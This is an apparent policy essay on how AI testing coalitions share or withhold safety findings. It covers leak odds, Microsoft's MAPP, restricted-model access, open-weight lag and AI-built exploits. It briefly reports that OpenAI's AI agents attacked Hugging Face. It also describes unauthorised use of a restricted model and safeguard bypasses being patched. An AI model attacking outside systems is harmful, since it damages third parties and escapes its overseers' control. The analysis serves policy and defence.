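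However, many of these efforts began before the ban, which then gave their supporters a new argument. In April, Britain's technology secretary called for a "decisive move" towards backing British AI companies and announced a plan for AI hardware, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Four days after the ban, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, but £1.1 billion of that was for the hardware plan announced in April (Hansard).

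The debate in Brussels over whether Europe needs to develop its own frontier technology continued after the June ban. In September, von der Leyen said Europe could get the most value from the technology without developing it itself, according to *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa*. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, has cited the ban to argue the opposite. His company would benefit if Europe agreed with him, but he is right that Europeans had no say in when access ended or resumed.

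The projects that some 80 companies presented at the December event were also worth far less than the estimated cost of sovereign AI. They totaled a little over €3 billion. The EU's own upper estimate of the cost is €18 billion, about six times as much, while CCIA Europe, a trade body made up mainly of American companies, puts it at €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. CCIA's figure is probably on the high side, because its members sell the products that Europe would be replacing.

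Open-weight models are a quicker substitute, because nobody can switch off a copy a government has already downloaded. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. But price and quality can explain such choices even if nobody fears a ban. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive said the switch halved costs and improved performance overall.

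How much a substitute helps also depends on why a government wants access. A bank can search its software for flaws with any good enough model, but AISI's testers need the particular model that is about to be released. They would learn almost nothing about the safeguards on Anthropic's next Mythos from testing a British frontier model or a downloaded Chinese one. Alternatives can therefore reduce a country's dependence on American models for defence while leaving its testing institute as dependent as before.

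So far the evidence doesn't support the strong form of either reading. Governments that lost access mostly started with the easier steps of lobbying, avoiding a public quarrel and using another American model. None is known to have changed a law to get access back, and none yet has a domestic model to replace what it lost. This assessment could change, since private concessions may come to light later and new laboratories take years to build.

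Repeated bans would make building a domestic model more attractive. Suppose such a model is worth 5 units a year to a country that has lost access to every better model, and nothing otherwise. If the country puts the chance of losing access at 10% a year, the domestic model is worth an average of 0.5 units a year. If a ban raises that estimate to 40%, the average rises to 2 units, even though the ban lasted less than three weeks.

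The estimate would fall again if allies believed a promise of access. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete directly with American and Chinese developers. They recommend that Britain run frontier models on its own computers, where a foreign government can't switch them off, and negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments.

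## How does confidential test information reach outsiders?

A government without access to a new model may still find out what the testers learned about it. The developer or an institute can publish the finding, or someone inside a member organisation can disclose it. An intruder can steal it, or use the model without permission and rediscover the finding. An outsider can also sometimes infer it from what the members do.

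Publication is the only one of these routes that the source controls. When AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the model's announcement, it could leave out whatever would help an attacker, which isn't possible with a leak. Thurnherr points out that leaked test results could also lead a rival to pursue lines of research it hadn't thought promising.

### Working out a secret from what members do

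Software companies have long known that outsiders can infer a security flaw from the update that fixes it. The update changes the faulty part of the program, so an attacker who compares the old and new versions can find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Microsoft (2008) complained that attack code sometimes appeared within hours of its monthly updates. Defenders also had to work out the flaws from the updates, and Sourcefire, a security firm, needed around eight hours to understand a flaw and build a detector for it, according to Microsoft (2009).

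Members of a testing coalition could reveal test results in a similar way. If the banks of ten countries all replaced the same software in one week, an outsider would suspect that a test had found a flaw and would know which software to examine. Outsiders can also learn from restrictions on a model. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the American government in June 2026, anyone could guess that officials were worried about it, though not what they had found.

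Such guesses can be wrong, because governments also issue warnings for reasons unrelated to a secret test. A coalition could make guessing harder by sending its warnings on fixed dates, much as Microsoft releases most of its updates on one day each month. But if the dates were a month apart, a finding made just after one date would not be sent out for almost a month.

### Why each new member adds risk

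Suppose that each member of a coalition has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, and that a leak by one makes a leak by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single member keeps the secret is 0.98. The chance that all *n* members keep it is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
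| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

The risk also builds up over time. Ten members who have to keep a secret for five years have a 64% chance of failing.

Each new member makes a leak more likely, and a leak would end the other members' advantage from knowing the secret. This is a form of the crowding in Buchanan's theory of clubs. If a secret is worth 2 to each member while it is kept and nothing after a leak, its average value to each member is about 1.6 in a group of ten and 1.1 in a group of thirty.

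In practice, members' risks aren't independent. If every leak came from a break-in at one shared document system, and the chance of a break-in were 2%, the risk would be 2% whether the group had ten members or thirty. Size can also make each member more careless, because the source of a leak is harder to trace in a large group. If risks were independent and the yearly risk per member rose from 2% to 3% in a group of thirty, the chance of a leak would rise from 45% to 60%.

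Some members are also riskier than others. If nine careful members have a 0.5% risk each and a careless one has a 15% risk, the average is still about 2%, and the chance of a leak is 19%, almost the same as before. But excluding the careless member would cut it to 4%, whereas excluding one of ten equally risky members would only cut it from 18% to 17%. A coalition that can tell who is careless therefore has much more to gain from choosing its members well than from staying small.

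### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The 2% is only an illustration. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in October 2008, gives a better idea of how often members leak. Microsoft tells security firms about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the patches, so that the firms can have antivirus and network protections ready at the same time. The programme had 47 members in July 2009 and more than 100 by March 2025, according to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025).

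Members originally got one day's notice. In 2013 Microsoft extended this to three business days for the longest-standing members, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft expands bug info-sharing programme*. Under Microsoft's current rules, experienced members who share their own threat data get five days, and those in the tier below get 24 hours. Firms required by national law to report flaws get six hours. Firms that help check Microsoft's guidance have a separate, invitation-only tier. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team ran the programme, explained that Microsoft kept the notice short to limit the damage if the information leaked.

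*Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012) reported that confidential demonstration code for a flaw in all versions of Windows leaked to a Chinese-language forum in March 2012. According to SecurityWeek, the researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised his own work in the code, which also contained markers used by Microsoft's security staff. On 3 May, more than a month later, Microsoft announced that it had expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its vulnerability-sharing group for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) gave no further details of the breach.

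Later suspicions have been harder to settle. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* reported that Microsoft nevertheless said it remained committed to its members in China and elsewhere.

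In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies. Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and it first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The patches came out on 8 July, so the last two notices fit the five-day and one-day tiers. Because the attempts began before the patches came out, the attackers couldn't have learned of the flaws from the patches, and some experts concluded that a member had probably misused the information.

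That suspicion is reasonable, but the information could have come from elsewhere. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so people outside MAPP had known about them for weeks. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for at least some of the attacks, which Beijing denied. The company has not publicly blamed a MAPP member, and a spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

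Microsoft restricted its Chinese members anyway. That July it stopped giving demonstration code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments. Chinese law has required such reports within 48 hours since 2021, and at least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP. They had previously received at least 24 hours' notice. The spokesman said they would now get a general description when the patches came out, but under the current rules they are supposed to receive it six hours earlier.

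The new limit makes sense if the Chinese law covers flaws that a firm hears about from Microsoft. A firm with five days' notice would have to tell its government about a flaw three days before the patch. With six hours' notice, the deadline falls almost two days after the patch, although the firm could still report sooner. Microsoft could apply the limit without proving that anyone had leaked, but honest Chinese firms and their customers also lost protection.

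If MAPP always had at least 47 members between July 2009 and July 2025, its firms spent a combined total of at least 750 years in the programme. One breach was publicly confirmed in that time, a rate of at most about 0.13% per member per year. Including the two firms suspected in 2021 and the one suspected in 2025 raises the rate to about 0.5%. At that rate, a group of thirty would have a 14% chance of at least one leak each year. The true rate is probably higher, because a firm that quietly passes on a secret may never be caught. MAPP members also have to keep most secrets for only a few days, while a testing coalition might need its members to stay silent for months.

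### Restricted models and findings that got out in 2026

The clearest case of unauthorised use involves Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report that outsiders had reached the model through a vendor's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that a small group from a private online forum was using the model and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly still had access when the story broke (Fortune, 2026).

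Anthropic confirmed the investigation but not the group's account of its actions. A source alleged that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. If Bloomberg's report is right, the official partners had exclusive access to Mythos for less than a day. Other governments would have gained nothing unless someone in the group passed on what they learned, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

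The case also shows that counting only members understates the risk, because suppliers and contractors can leak too. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 by June. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 64% for 50 organisations and 98% for 200, even without counting their contractors.

One restricted test finding came out at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, when Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the general who heads the National Security Agency. Twelve days later, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official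 says*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, so the claim about "almost all" systems rests mainly on Warner's account of what the general said.

Foreign governments thus learned the gist of an American test without spying, and could use it as a reason to check their own systems. But Warner didn't say where the weaknesses were, which an attacker or a defender would need to know. A coalition member who hears only the gist from a partner learns no more than someone who watched the hearing.

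It can also be unclear whether a disclosure broke any rule. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information" outside company procedures (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

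The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three also wrote that another of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell whether METR received anything it shouldn't have without seeing the material, but the dismissals give other employees a good reason to tell testers less.

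Other incidents involved no confirmed loss of a restricted model. In October Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral, a security start-up, had broken into some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the intruders had not reached its source code or model parameters (TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). They did read meeting transcripts and internal messages, which might have mentioned unreleased models. A podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, called it "entirely possible" that China was stealing the parameters of American models, but offered no evidence of a theft.

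American developers have also accused Chinese companies of training models on answers from American models. The claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remain unverified, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Astra was already on sale, so a company could have collected its answers without a tester's help.

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that an institute in the Network leaked a restricted model or finding. This is only mildly reassuring because most of the institutes have held little confidential material of this kind.

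### What the protective rules cost

A **non-disclosure agreement** is a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information secret. It works best against a company that has something to lose, such as the place in MAPP that DPTech lost. It works less well against a government, which is harder to sue, and it can't reliably bind a firm whose national law requires it to report what it knows. The drawback is that a tester who finds a danger may need the developer's permission to warn anyone about it.

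**Originator control** means a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. Intelligence services rely heavily on this rule. In a testing coalition, AISI would have to ask a developer before telling Canada about a flaw, and Canada would have to ask again before telling a Canadian bank. If each answer took three days, the bank would hear after six days, as long as AISI waited to publish its results on Mythos.

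Courts can also order disclosure against the source's wishes. In February 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to let the British government keep secret seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that disclosure without American consent would endanger future sharing. The court ruled against him partly because an American judge had already made similar findings public. The case showed that ministers could guarantee secrecy only as far as the law allowed. Parliament narrowed the courts' power to order such disclosures in 2013.

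Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the protocol. The labels are not legally binding, so they depend on trust.

| Label | Who may see the information | What the recipient can't do |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Tell colleagues, even those who would fix the problem |
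| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Warn clients |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Warn the rest of the industry |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | Publish it |
| CLEAR | Anyone | No limit on sharing |

An official who received a RED report about a way to bypass a model's safeguards could stop using the model personally, but couldn't explain the problem to the engineers who run it for the ministry. An AMBER report would usually be more useful, though many more people could leak it.

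**Classification** adds criminal penalties for leaks and limits information to people a government has vetted. This shuts out most of the bank engineers and volunteer programmers who would have to repair a flaw. A coalition would also need agreements under which each member protects the others' secrets. And classification doesn't stop officials from describing a secret in outline. After OpenAI and Anthropic gave congressional staff classified briefings on their hacking models in 2026, an aide described the topics to a reporter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

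**Testing on the developer's own systems** means the tester never holds a copy of the model. The developer can record what testers do and cut off their access at once. However, it may also see their questions, which a government might want to hide if they concern its own weak points or nuclear secrets. The developer also decides how long testers can stay. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days at its offices to look into the Hugging Face attack. That was an incident inquiry, but a test under the same conditions would leave little time to follow up an odd result. Testers still remember what they saw, so the arrangement protects the model better than the findings.

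These rules cannot stop outsiders from inferring confidential information unless members also avoid visibly acting on it. Van Horenbeeck wrote that MAPP members could not release their protections before Microsoft's update, even if the protections were ready. That delay is tolerable when it lasts six hours to five days. A government that accepted the same condition for a month would have to leave its hospitals exposed to an attack it knew about, so the warning would be worth very little during that month.

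## How quickly does the information lose its value?

A finding can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. The developer may release the model, an institute may publish its results, or the finding may stop mattering. How soon that happens depends on the type of information. A warning about a fake website can be useless within a day, while skill at testing models can stay useful for years.

### From private finding to publication

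The best measure of a member's head start would be the time from when AISI receives a model to when it publishes its findings. AISI rarely says when it received a model, so the table counts from the day the developer announced or released it. The true head start was longer than the table shows for the three models that AISI tested before release.

| Model | Announced or released | Findings published | Days between |
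|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Apparently by 27 July 2026 | 11 at most |

During the 28 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 13 days for o1, outsiders could buy the model and test it themselves, so members' only advantage was whatever the institutes' own tests could add. Outsiders could not do this with Mythos, so its six days were more exclusive than the longer periods. Kimi K3 was already available to everyone. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared about a month after CAISI had reportedly been told to stop issuing public reports, so the halt may not have covered Chinese models, or not at first.

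The length of the exclusive period before release is harder to establish. Given the 30 days in the American executive order of June 2026, a few weeks is a reasonable guess for a well-placed government, but a lower-priority ally may get only days.

Findings about safeguards can lose their value sooner because the developer has a strong incentive to fix the weaknesses they reveal. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic had a filter against the Amazon researchers' technique within 18 days of the June ban. After such a repair, the finding is mainly useful for suggesting what to try on other models.

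### How long a model stays on top

A finding about the best model also becomes less relevant when a better one arrives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

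Some of those changes were small. In Epoch's table from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. A government that had tested one would have learned much of what it needed to know about the other's general level. Larger changes also happen. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 174, according to Globaia, though that score isn't strictly comparable with the July scores because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models.

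A finding about an older model remains true after a newer one comes out. If Mythos Preview could take over a small company network in April, attackers with a model that good can still do it in December. By then, the finding shows only the minimum that attackers can do, and officials who want to know the worst they could do need a new test. Details about a model can also stay relevant for as long as someone uses it. A ministry with a three-year contract for an older model needs to know its weaknesses for all three years. Seven weeks is therefore a better guide to how often an institute needs a new model to test than to how long its reports remain useful.

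### When open-weight models catch up

Early access to a closed model loses most of its exclusivity once anyone can download a model that is about as good. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

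AISI matched an open model with the closed model whose results were closest, then compared their release dates. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as two closed models from February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the comparison on simulated networks less because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain such a long task.

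These lags measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, which may differ from how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI likewise warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI tested only hacking, so the lag for other capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, could be quite different.

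Direct evidence on Mythos Preview came in August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the model's parameters for two weeks of safety work, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic later tested how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits, which are working attacks based on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If Z.ai kept to its schedule, outsiders could download a model that almost matched Mythos Preview on that test about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

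Anthropic was warning about a competitor, so it had an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, gave a less dramatic estimate. Its *Open-weight models* reports that, on an index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would put it behind Mythos Preview. An index is less sensitive to one favourable result, so six to seven months is probably the better general figure, though the exploit test is evidence that some of the gap can close sooner.

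Open models seem to catch up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted searches for flaws, only two months after Mythos's launch. By Z.ai's own figures, repeated in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A bank that mainly wants to search its own code might therefore lose its exclusive advantage within a few months, even while the best closed model remains well ahead at building attacks.

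### Could small models have found the same flaw?

Outsiders may not even need to wait for a rival as good as Mythos. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, then showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. If smaller models could also detect most of Mythos's other discoveries, Anthropic's partners would have received little that outsiders couldn't have got more cheaply.

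The demonstration doesn't show that the small models were real substitutes, because Fort already knew that the flaw existed. To show that, someone would have to give them the whole search and count their false alarms as well as their discoveries.

Anthropic says Mythos detected the flaw and also built a working exploit without human help. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks worried them most. Epoch AI notes that two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, similarly reported that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. These partners aren't neutral, but Fort's demonstration doesn't contradict them.

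His result matters more for keeping individual findings secret. If a coalition lets slip that a certain program contains an old flaw, an outsider may need only a cheap model to find it, so the hint can be worth almost as much as the full report.

### Software flaws before and after the repair

Software flaws used to stay secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, estimated that these exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year. Those figures date from when people did the searching. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing doesn't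 prove that AI found them, but a government that keeps a flaw secret today should expect someone else to find it much sooner.

Advance knowledge of a flaw is useful to a defender until its own machines are patched, but an attacker can use the flaw until everyone else has installed the patch too. Skilled people often took days or weeks to work out an attack from a patch. WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch.

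AI has greatly shortened that interval. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of Anthropic's models 18 fixes from Firefox's public source code, all to the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight exploits in about 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release the same fixes after adding them to its public code, so an attacker with Mythos could have had a working exploit weeks before users could install the fix.

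The researchers then tested Mythos on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code isn't public. Mythos built complete attacks for eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service for large organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of machines, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

In the Firefox experiment, the models attacked one component on its own under laboratory conditions, while a real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. But Epoch AI later ran a more realistic test with the open-weight GLM-5.3, which had to break out of the complete browser and read a file on the victim's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM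 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, states that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

Secrecy after the repair is therefore less useful than it was. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. If a model can reconstruct the flaw from the repair in two days, this delay protects them much less. A coalition would help its members most by warning them before the repair becomes visible in public code. If the warning arrives a week later, attackers may already know about the flaw.

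### Threat indicators

Threat indicators are traces that defenders use to recognise an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a fake website. Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 99% of the malware fingerprints in one large dataset appeared for 58 seconds or less, because attackers alter the malware slightly for each new use.

Fake websites last a little longer. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) is a year-long study of phishing, in which criminals lure people to a false login page. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A warning that had to wait three days for a developer's consent would arrive after the average campaign had ended.

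An attacker can replace a file or an address almost at once but needs longer to learn a new way of working. A description of how a group gets into banks therefore stays useful longer than a list of the addresses it used last week. The same should hold for jailbreaks. A developer can block an exact phrase within hours, but the general trick behind it may work on several models until their developers retrain them. Nobody can easily measure how long such methods last, because groups don't announce when they abandon one.

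### Tests that models have seen or outgrown

A private set of test questions loses its value once models have trained on it or become good enough to answer every question. Secrecy guards against the first but not the second, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years.

AISI's hardest tests have lasted less time than that. By the time it announced its hardest simulated network in December 2026, two OpenAI models had already beaten it. A test that the best models pass can still help measure others. AISI used The Last Ones to assess GLM-5.2 about three months after Mythos Preview first completed it. But a coalition that promised its members private tests of the best models would have to keep building new tests, probably several a year.

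### What a secret is worth over time

A simple formula combines the effects of ageing and leaks. Suppose that a finding gives a member an advantage of *v* in its first week. The advantage shrinks at a rate *d* as the finding ages, so after *t* weeks it is *v* × exp(−*dt*), where exp stands for the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Outsiders may also learn the secret early, at a rate *h*, so the chance that it is still secret after *t* weeks is exp(−*ht*). Multiplying the two gives the expected advantage at that moment. Adding up these amounts from the day members learn the finding until its planned release after *T* weeks gives

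V = v × (1 − exp(−(d + h)T)) / (d + h).

The inputs are all illustrative. Let *v* be 1, so that the unit is one week's advantage from a fresh finding. Assume the finding loses half its value every seven weeks, which is Epoch's median time at the top, so *d* is about 0.099. The table uses two weekly leak rates. The pessimistic rate, 0.05, gives a 93% chance of a leak within a year. The lower rate, 0.003, gives a 14% chance, which is roughly what we would expect from thirty members if they leaked at the rate implied by the known and suspected cases among Microsoft's security partners.

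| Weeks of exclusivity | Value without leaks | Value at leak rate 0.003 | Value at leak rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 13 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 26 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| 52 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 6.7 |

With four weeks of exclusivity, members lose only 0.3 even at the pessimistic leak rate. One extra week before release would bring them from 3.0 to 3.5, more than they would gain by preventing every leak. When exclusivity is this short, the release date is the main limit, so a coalition should ask for earlier access before it spends heavily on secrecy.

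Over a year, a finding loses more value to ageing than to leaks. A finding that neither aged nor leaked would be worth 52, and ageing alone reduces this to 10.0. Leaks at the pessimistic rate then remove a third of what remains, but at the rate suggested by Microsoft's programme they have little effect. Keeping the finding secret for a second six months adds at most 0.7, so the extra secrecy is worthwhile only if leaving outsiders uninformed for that time does less harm than this.

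The seven-week half-life is the weakest input, because a finding about an overtaken model can remain useful. If the value of a finding halved every four months instead, roughly the time open models take to catch up on Epoch's general index, four weeks of exclusivity would be worth 3.4 at the high leak rate, and a year would be worth 11.0. This change raises the one-year estimate by almost two thirds but barely affects the four-week estimate.

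The formula also assumes gradual decline, which suits capability findings better than flaws. Information about a flaw loses its defensive value all at once when the flaw is repaired, so *T* should end on that day. A threat indicator that loses half its value every day has a *d* of about 4.9, and even permanent secrecy would yield only 0.2 units. The indicator can still be worth sharing if its first-day value is very large, for example because it stops an attack on a power station.

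Testing takes up part of the exclusive period too. If an institute gets a model four weeks before release and spends three of them on tests, its partners have one week to act, worth 0.9 at the high leak rate. A one-week test would leave them three weeks, worth 2.4. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal. When findings lose value this quickly, that advice also makes sense for well-resourced institutes.

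### What lasts longer than a single finding

A single finding is a weak reward for joining a coalition. At 3 units, it would justify giving up only a little for membership, and a state that had already received it would have no reason to stay. A continuing supply is worth much more, and a state would have to remain a member to keep receiving it. If members received a finding of this kind every seven weeks, each four weeks before outsiders, they would get about 22 units in a year. That is more than three times the value of one finding kept secret all year at the same leak rate. The total would be lower if the findings overlapped.

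Working relationships also stay useful when a new model comes out. An official who knows which tester to call can ask about the new model and get explanations that never appear in a report. But these contacts depend on particular people. If a partner's main contact leaves, as two directors of the American centre did in 2026, the partner has to start again.

Testing skill probably keeps its value longest. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and can give a new model many of the tasks that older ones attempted, so it can see immediately whether something has changed. When a competitor releases a new model, AISI's last report becomes dated, but its staff's experience is still useful. They still have to write harder tests as models improve, and that gets easier with practice. Outsiders can read the Network's guidance, but they don't get to practice testing beside an experienced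 team, and neither do members that never run the models themselves.

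## What is lost when safety findings are kept from outsiders?

A finding about an AI model costs much more to produce than to share. Suppose an institute spends 20 on a test, and the result is worth 3 to each of ten members and 2 to each of thirty outsiders. If the members keep the result to themselves, they get a total of 30. Sharing it with the outsiders would give them 60 and might cost 3, or 0.1 per outsider, for translation and follow-up questions. Secrecy therefore forgoes a net gain of 57, almost twice what the members get from the finding.

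Letting any state join reduces this waste but doesn't end it. If membership costs 3, a state that would gain only 2 stays out, even though the institute could have served it for 0.1. Any charge for a non-rival good turns away people whom the supplier could serve for almost nothing.

Secrecy can also make membership more attractive without helping the members. In the earlier example, halving what outsiders obtained tripled the members' advantage, but the members themselves obtained nothing more. Members gain from secrecy only if it brings in states that contribute something, such as money for tests.

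### When an outsider's failure harms members

An uninformed outsider probably harms others as well as itself, because banks, hospitals and ministries in many countries run the same software. The calculation so far leaves out this wider harm. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) that the main danger AI poses to finance is one of scale, because attackers can find a flaw in a widely used program and use it against many institutions at about the same time. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that attackers may target regions with weaker defences, and calls for more information sharing.

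The kind of harm the IMF's economists warn about has happened before. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software, now called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to multinationals such as the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. One of NotPetya's tools exploited a Windows flaw that the American National Security Agency had reportedly known about for years before it told Microsoft. The WannaCry attack had used the same flaw against British hospitals a month earlier, so the agency's secrecy hurt a close ally. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because many of the victims hadn't installed Microsoft's patch.

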